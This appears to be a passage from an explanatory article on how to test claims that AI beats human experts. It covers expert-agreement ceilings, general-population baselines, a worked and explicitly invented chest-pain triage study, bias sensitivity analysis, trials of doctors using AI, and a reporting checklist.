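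The human figure also depends on how the researchers calculate it. For many pairs, no one but the person who supplied the answer had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. They report 83% agreement when using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. They also chose the filters partly because these raised agreement in this dataset, so agreement might be lower on new proposals.

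Fable 5's score of 60% has a margin of about 10 points either way, and it may combine two very different results. The model scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same runs, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. Both proposals in each of those pairs answered the same question, and the models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. The overall gap between Fable 5 and the researchers therefore seems to reflect a specific bias as well as weaker judgment.

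A model can also exceed human agreement without being a better judge than the experts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists comparing research hypotheses agreed 61% of the time, and models trained on their ratings did better. By the formula above, a perfect judge would score about 73%, roughly 12 points higher than the scientists' agreement rate. A model trained on many ratings can be better than one scientist at predicting another's opinion, but that doesn't show it is better at finding true hypotheses.

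The measure of agreement matters too. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a panel of human reviewers. A model could score proposals close to the panel's average and still rank them differently, which is a problem for someone choosing which project to fund. Overall, the AI judges' rankings matched the panel's less well than individual reviewers' rankings did.

### Ordinary adults instead of experts

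In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing AI with people in general. Researchers would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. They would then report the share of people that the AI outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

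This avoids arguments about who counts as an expert, and a percentile is more informative than a single average. But it takes many participants to measure the top of the range precisely, because only two people in a sample of 200 adults are in the top 1%.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, uses the median human as its baseline. When it launched, every leading AI model tested scored below 1%. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra has since used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, in a run with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, accepts in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model has surpassed human parity by this measure. This result supports the claim that the model beats typical players, but not that it beats the best ones.

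Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want a scale based on everyone in the world. Each level would stand for a certain rarity of success:

share of people who succeed = 1 / *B*^level

*B* measures how quickly success becomes rarer as the level rises. If *B* is 10, one person in 1,000 can do a level 3 task. The researchers estimate that *B* is about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume (roughly, how long a task is). About one person in 130 would then succeed at level 3 for knowledge, but only about one in 33,000 for volume. The same level can therefore describe very different abilities unless researchers adjust the scales.

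Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to use existing test results to estimate how that population would do. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse. Both checks also required much less extrapolation than estimating results for the whole world.

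Neither proposal can replace experts for most safety thresholds. Suppose one adult in 1,000 could find the mistake in a virology experiment. An AI that outperformed 99% of adults might still be worse than everyone who could find it. But ordinary adults are the right participants for testing whether AI helps a novice do something dangerous. Researchers can give one group the AI and another only the usual tools, such as web search, and compare how far each gets.

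## A full protocol, worked through on one study

Suppose a company says that its AI system is better than emergency physicians at detecting life-threatening causes of chest pain at triage, the quick first assessment when a patient arrives. The study below and all its numbers are invented to show how to test such a claim step by step. Reuters reports that Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will test triage in emergency waiting rooms, which may address a similar question.

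### The nine steps

1. Register the claim. The researchers post it in a public registry: among adults who arrive with chest pain at four named hospitals, version 3.1 of the system flags more of those with a life-threatening cause than the physicians on duty do, and clears almost as many of the others. They also list the causes that count, including heart attack, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection. If they waited for the results, they could pick whichever diseases favored the system. A skeptic should compare the registered claim with the published one, and check that the researchers registered it before the first patient arrived.

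2. Enroll consecutive patients. The study takes every adult with chest pain, day and night, except people who arrive in cardiac arrest or refuse consent. The researchers want about 240 dangerous cases, and they expect 6% of patients to have one, so they need about 4,000 patients. Together the hospitals see 40 a day, so enrollment takes a little over three months. Adding extra heart attacks would be quicker, but it could change how readily physicians suspect one. The hospitals' arrival logs show whether anyone is missing. If they list 5,000 eligible patients and the study has 4,100, the researchers need to explain what happened to the other 900.

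3. Freeze the system. The developer chooses the threshold for flagging a patient using last year's records from other hospitals, and then can't change it. Only the first run on each patient counts, because a hospital would run the system once. Time-stamped logs should show that nobody changed the software during the study.

4. Choose the physicians and their tools. All 40 emergency physicians on the schedule take part, because volunteers might be unusually good or unusually interested in AI. They have their normal few minutes with the patient, and can use reference works, risk calculators and colleagues, but not AI. The system gets the nurse's notes, the vital signs, the electrocardiogram and the medical record. Only the physician can see that the patient is gray and sweating, but that would also be true in practice, so the comparison keeps this advantage. One thing to check is who normally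 does triage at these hospitals. If nurses do, the study has not tested the people whom the system would assist or replace.

5. Establish the truth. Once the physician has locked in an answer, the hospital urgently tests everyone whom either the physician or the system flagged. This protects patients and reduces verification bias. Physicians who know about this safety net might become careless, so the researchers compare how often they flag patients with how often they ordered urgent tests before the study. The researchers then follow every patient for 30 days through phone calls, hospital records and the death register. Three specialists from other hospitals review the 900 patients who had an abnormal test, a hospital stay or a return visit, or who died, along with 200 others chosen at random. They see neither triage answer, and they vote separately before they discuss a case. A skeptic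 should ask how many patients the researchers lost track of, and whether the panel counted heart attacks that began weeks after the visit.

6. Plan the grading. The main result needs no graders, because a program can compare each flag with the panel's verdict. A secondary result, whether each side suspected the right disease, does need them. Physicians and system both enter one disease on the same form, and two graders mark the answers without knowing the source. The paper should report their kappa from before any discussion, and how often they could guess which answers came from the AI.

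7. Set the margin. A system could catch every dangerous case by flagging everyone, so the researchers also limit false alarms. The system's specificity may be at most 5 points below the physicians'. With 940 safe patients in every 1,000, that means up to 47 extra urgent workups, which the hospitals say is about the most they could handle. A skeptic should check who chose the margin and whether they had seen any results.

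8. Analyze the results as registered. The researchers compare the system and the physicians on the same patients, and the confidence intervals allow for variation among both patients and physicians. The claim succeeds only if sensitivity is higher and the loss of specificity stays within the margin. The paper should label any other comparison as exploratory.

9. Release the data. The researchers publish their code, the panel's verdicts, the system's outputs and each physician's answers without names. The medical records stay private, but outside groups can apply to run other systems on them inside a secure hospital computer. The best check at this stage is for one of those groups to reproduce the main result.

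### The result and what it justifies

The researchers lose track of 100 of the 4,100 patients. Of the other 4,000, 240 had a life-threatening cause.

| | System | Physicians | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged, of 240 | 211 (88%) | 192 (80%) | 7.9 points (1.8 to 14.1) |
| Other patients cleared, of 3,760 | 2,557 (68%) | 2,632 (70%) | −2.0 points (−4.4 to 0.4) |

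(The intervals assume that the physicians' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 points and their specificities one of 6.)

The system passes both tests. It caught 33 dangerous cases that the physicians missed, the physicians caught 14 that it missed, and both missed 15. Without the 30-day follow-up, those 15 would have gone unnoticed, and the scores would have been 94% for the system and 85% for the physicians. For every 1,000 patients, the system catches about five more dangerous cases than the physicians and raises 19 more false alarms.

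The result justifies this sentence: "Among 4,000 consecutive adults with chest pain at four hospitals, version 3.1 flagged 88% of those with a life-threatening cause, compared with 80% for the 40 emergency physicians on duty, and cleared 68% of the others, compared with 70% for the physicians."

The study does not show that AI is better than emergency physicians at diagnosing chest pain, because it tested one yes-or-no decision in the first few minutes, and most of a diagnosis comes later. It also does not show that using this system at triage saves lives, because every patient had the benefit of both the physician's judgment and the system's, so there was no group without the system for comparison.

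### How much bias would overturn it

The researchers can test robustness by calculating how much too low the human baseline would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, a bias of 1.8 points would bring the lower end of the interval to zero, and a bias of 7.9 points would erase the lead. They can then estimate how much each known fault biased the baseline.

- The system flagged patients slightly more readily. If the physicians had accepted as many false alarms, they would have caught about 1.6 points more of the dangerous cases (assuming an ROC curve of the usual shape), which leaves a lead of 6.3 points.
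- At the same 6% rate, about six of the 100 lost patients had a dangerous condition. If the physicians caught all six and the system none, the lead falls to 5.3 points.
- The lead comes from only 19 patients. If the panel was wrong to count five of the 33 cases that only the system caught, the interval would include zero.

Correcting for the first two faults would reduce the lead to about 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with this study's data. The system probably did better than these physicians, but a hospital should want a second study before relying on it.

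Microsoft's result is much harder to overturn. Access to references raised physicians' scores by about 14 points, but the AI still led by 47. A fault of 14 points would more than erase the lead in the chest pain study, while erasing Microsoft's remaining lead would take more than three further faults of that size. So people who say baseline faults don't matter when the gap is large have a point, at least about who scored higher on those cases.

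But a large gap doesn't help if the test measured the wrong thing. In the earlier example of routine and hard cases, the AI led on the test but would have lost in the clinic, even though every score was accurate. Baseline faults also matter to anyone who quotes the size of Microsoft's advantage, which looks much larger when the physicians work from memory.

### Models change faster than studies finish

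A study like this is slow and expensive. If three specialists each spend 20 minutes per record on 1,100 records, their review alone takes 1,100 hours and costs $220,000 at $200 an hour. Enrollment, follow-up and panel review would take at least six months, and by then the company may have replaced version 3.1. Real trials have this problem too. A Kenyan trial of AI in primary care enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026.

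The human results stay useful for longer than the model's. Once the researchers have the physicians' answers and the panel's verdicts, they can run a new model on the stored records in a day or so. However, a new model may flag patients whom nobody urgently tested, and some of its correct flags could then count as false alarms. As with any reused test set, the hospitals should limit developers' access and hold some cases back. The researchers also need to replace the baseline when care changes, for example when a better blood test becomes available.

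Microsoft plans to give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs, 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. That will make it easier to test other systems under the same rules. But the journal cases are already public, so newer models could have trained on them, which would make the physicians' old scores a less useful comparison.

An evaluator with little money should make a smaller claim. Among 200 consecutive chest pain patients, only about 12 would be dangerous cases. Even if the system caught all 12, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%, so the evaluator can say "we found no misses in 12 cases" but not "it is as safe as a doctor." If two doctors read the same cases, the evaluator can compare the system with those two doctors, identified by name or description. Finding faults costs less. If the system repeatedly clears a patient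 with an obvious heart attack, the evaluator can report a serious problem without a human baseline.

### Trials of doctors who use AI

An AI that beats doctors on a test may still do little to help the doctors who use it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All had their usual resources, and some also had OpenAI's GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It also describes a 2025 trial by the same group on treatment decisions, in which GPT-4 did improve the doctors' scores.

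Two trials from 2026 show how much such results depend on what the doctors without AI could use. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult cases. Those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others. But the doctors without AI had no other resources to consult.

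The second trial, ALLIANCE, gave its comparison group more help. It tested Prof. Valmed, medical software cleared by European regulators, with 82 physicians and three rheumatology cases. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the physicians without the software could use anything except language models. In September, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported that physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it, but were right 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0%.

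Both groups first answered without consulting anything. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports initial scores of 22.2% for the group that then used the software and 23.3% for the other group. A study without a comparison group could have credited the software with an 11-point improvement, even though the other group improved by about 12 points using ordinary resources.

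The table also includes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues summarize. Scores measure different things in different rows, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, two ways of working with AI | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
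| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| ALLIANCE | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In ALLIANCE, doctors had little to gain from the software, because the software alone was no more accurate than they were. In the kidney trial, doctors often rejected good advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer only 48% of the time.

The time saved in ALLIANCE could still help a busy clinic. However, the doctors' average confidence after using the software was 57%, far above their accuracy, and three cases are too few to show how the software would perform across rheumatology. An earlier trial, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), found almost the opposite: students with a language model were more accurate but took 505 seconds per case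 instead of 287.

All of these trials used written cases. The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with an AI assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without an almost identical tool. Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may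 have had a useful benefit or none at all.

These two results are compatible. The 2025 study reports that AI prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. If that is a 16% reduction, clinicians without AI made errors in about 35% of visits, yet treatment failed in only about 2%, so most patients must recover despite the errors. Even if diagnostic errors caused every failure, cutting them by 16% would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need about 55,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more after allowing for differences among clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues had 9,691. For rarer outcomes, such as death and hospitalization, they cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000.

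The chest pain researchers could run a smaller trial if, instead of deaths, they counted dangerous cases that physicians miss at triage. Physicians missed 48 such cases among 4,000 patients, or 1.2%, and the system caught 33 of those. If physicians acted on half of its correct alerts, about as often as in the kidney trial, the rate would fall to about 0.8%. Detecting that drop would take about 19,000 patients, or 16 months at these four hospitals.

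### STARD-AI and a checklist

STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a guideline for reporting studies of AI's diagnostic accuracy. It extends STARD 2015, whose checklist covers how a study defined its tests, when it did them and what happened to each patient, according to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists what STARD-AI emphasizes, including where the data came from, how people labeled them, how developers built the system, and whether anyone tested it on outside data. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that STARD-AI's length may put researchers off and that the guideline will need regular updates.

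Researchers can report a study well and still have designed it badly. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it follows the core principles of the STARD-AI reporting guideline, and it reports using 25 patients with each of two liver cancers. One of those cancers is several times as common as the other, so the study's accuracy would not carry over directly to a clinic. QUADAS-C, a tool for judging bias in studies that compare tests, is closer to what a human baseline needs. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, it covers comparisons between AI models and clinicians, and its questions include whether both assessed the same patients and whether either could see the other's answers.

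The checklist below overlaps with both, but it also gives the consequence of each "no" for the claim.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers register the claim, main measure and margin before they saw results? | Treat the result as an idea to test in a new study |
| Did they take consecutive or randomly chosen cases from the setting in the claim? | Limit the claim to the test cases, or reweight |
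| Did they include people without the disease? | Say nothing about false alarms |
| Did they rule out that the AI saw the cases in training? | Part of the score may be memory |
| Did they check the truth in unsuspicious cases too, without using either side's answers? | Sensitivity and specificity may both be wrong |
| Did the right kind of experts work on the same cases, with their usual tools and time? | State the difference in the claim, such as "without references" |
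| Did graders mark both sides' answers without knowing the source? | Part of the gap may come from the graders |
| Did the developer fix the version and threshold in advance? | Expect a lower score elsewhere |
| Do the confidence intervals allow for variation among experts as well as cases? | Limit the claim to the experts tested |
| Would the lead survive the largest plausible fault in the baseline? | Call the result inconclusive |
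| Can outsiders rerun the analysis? | Wait for a second study before relying on it |
| Did a trial compare patients whose clinicians had the AI with patients whose clinicians did not? | Make no claim about better care |
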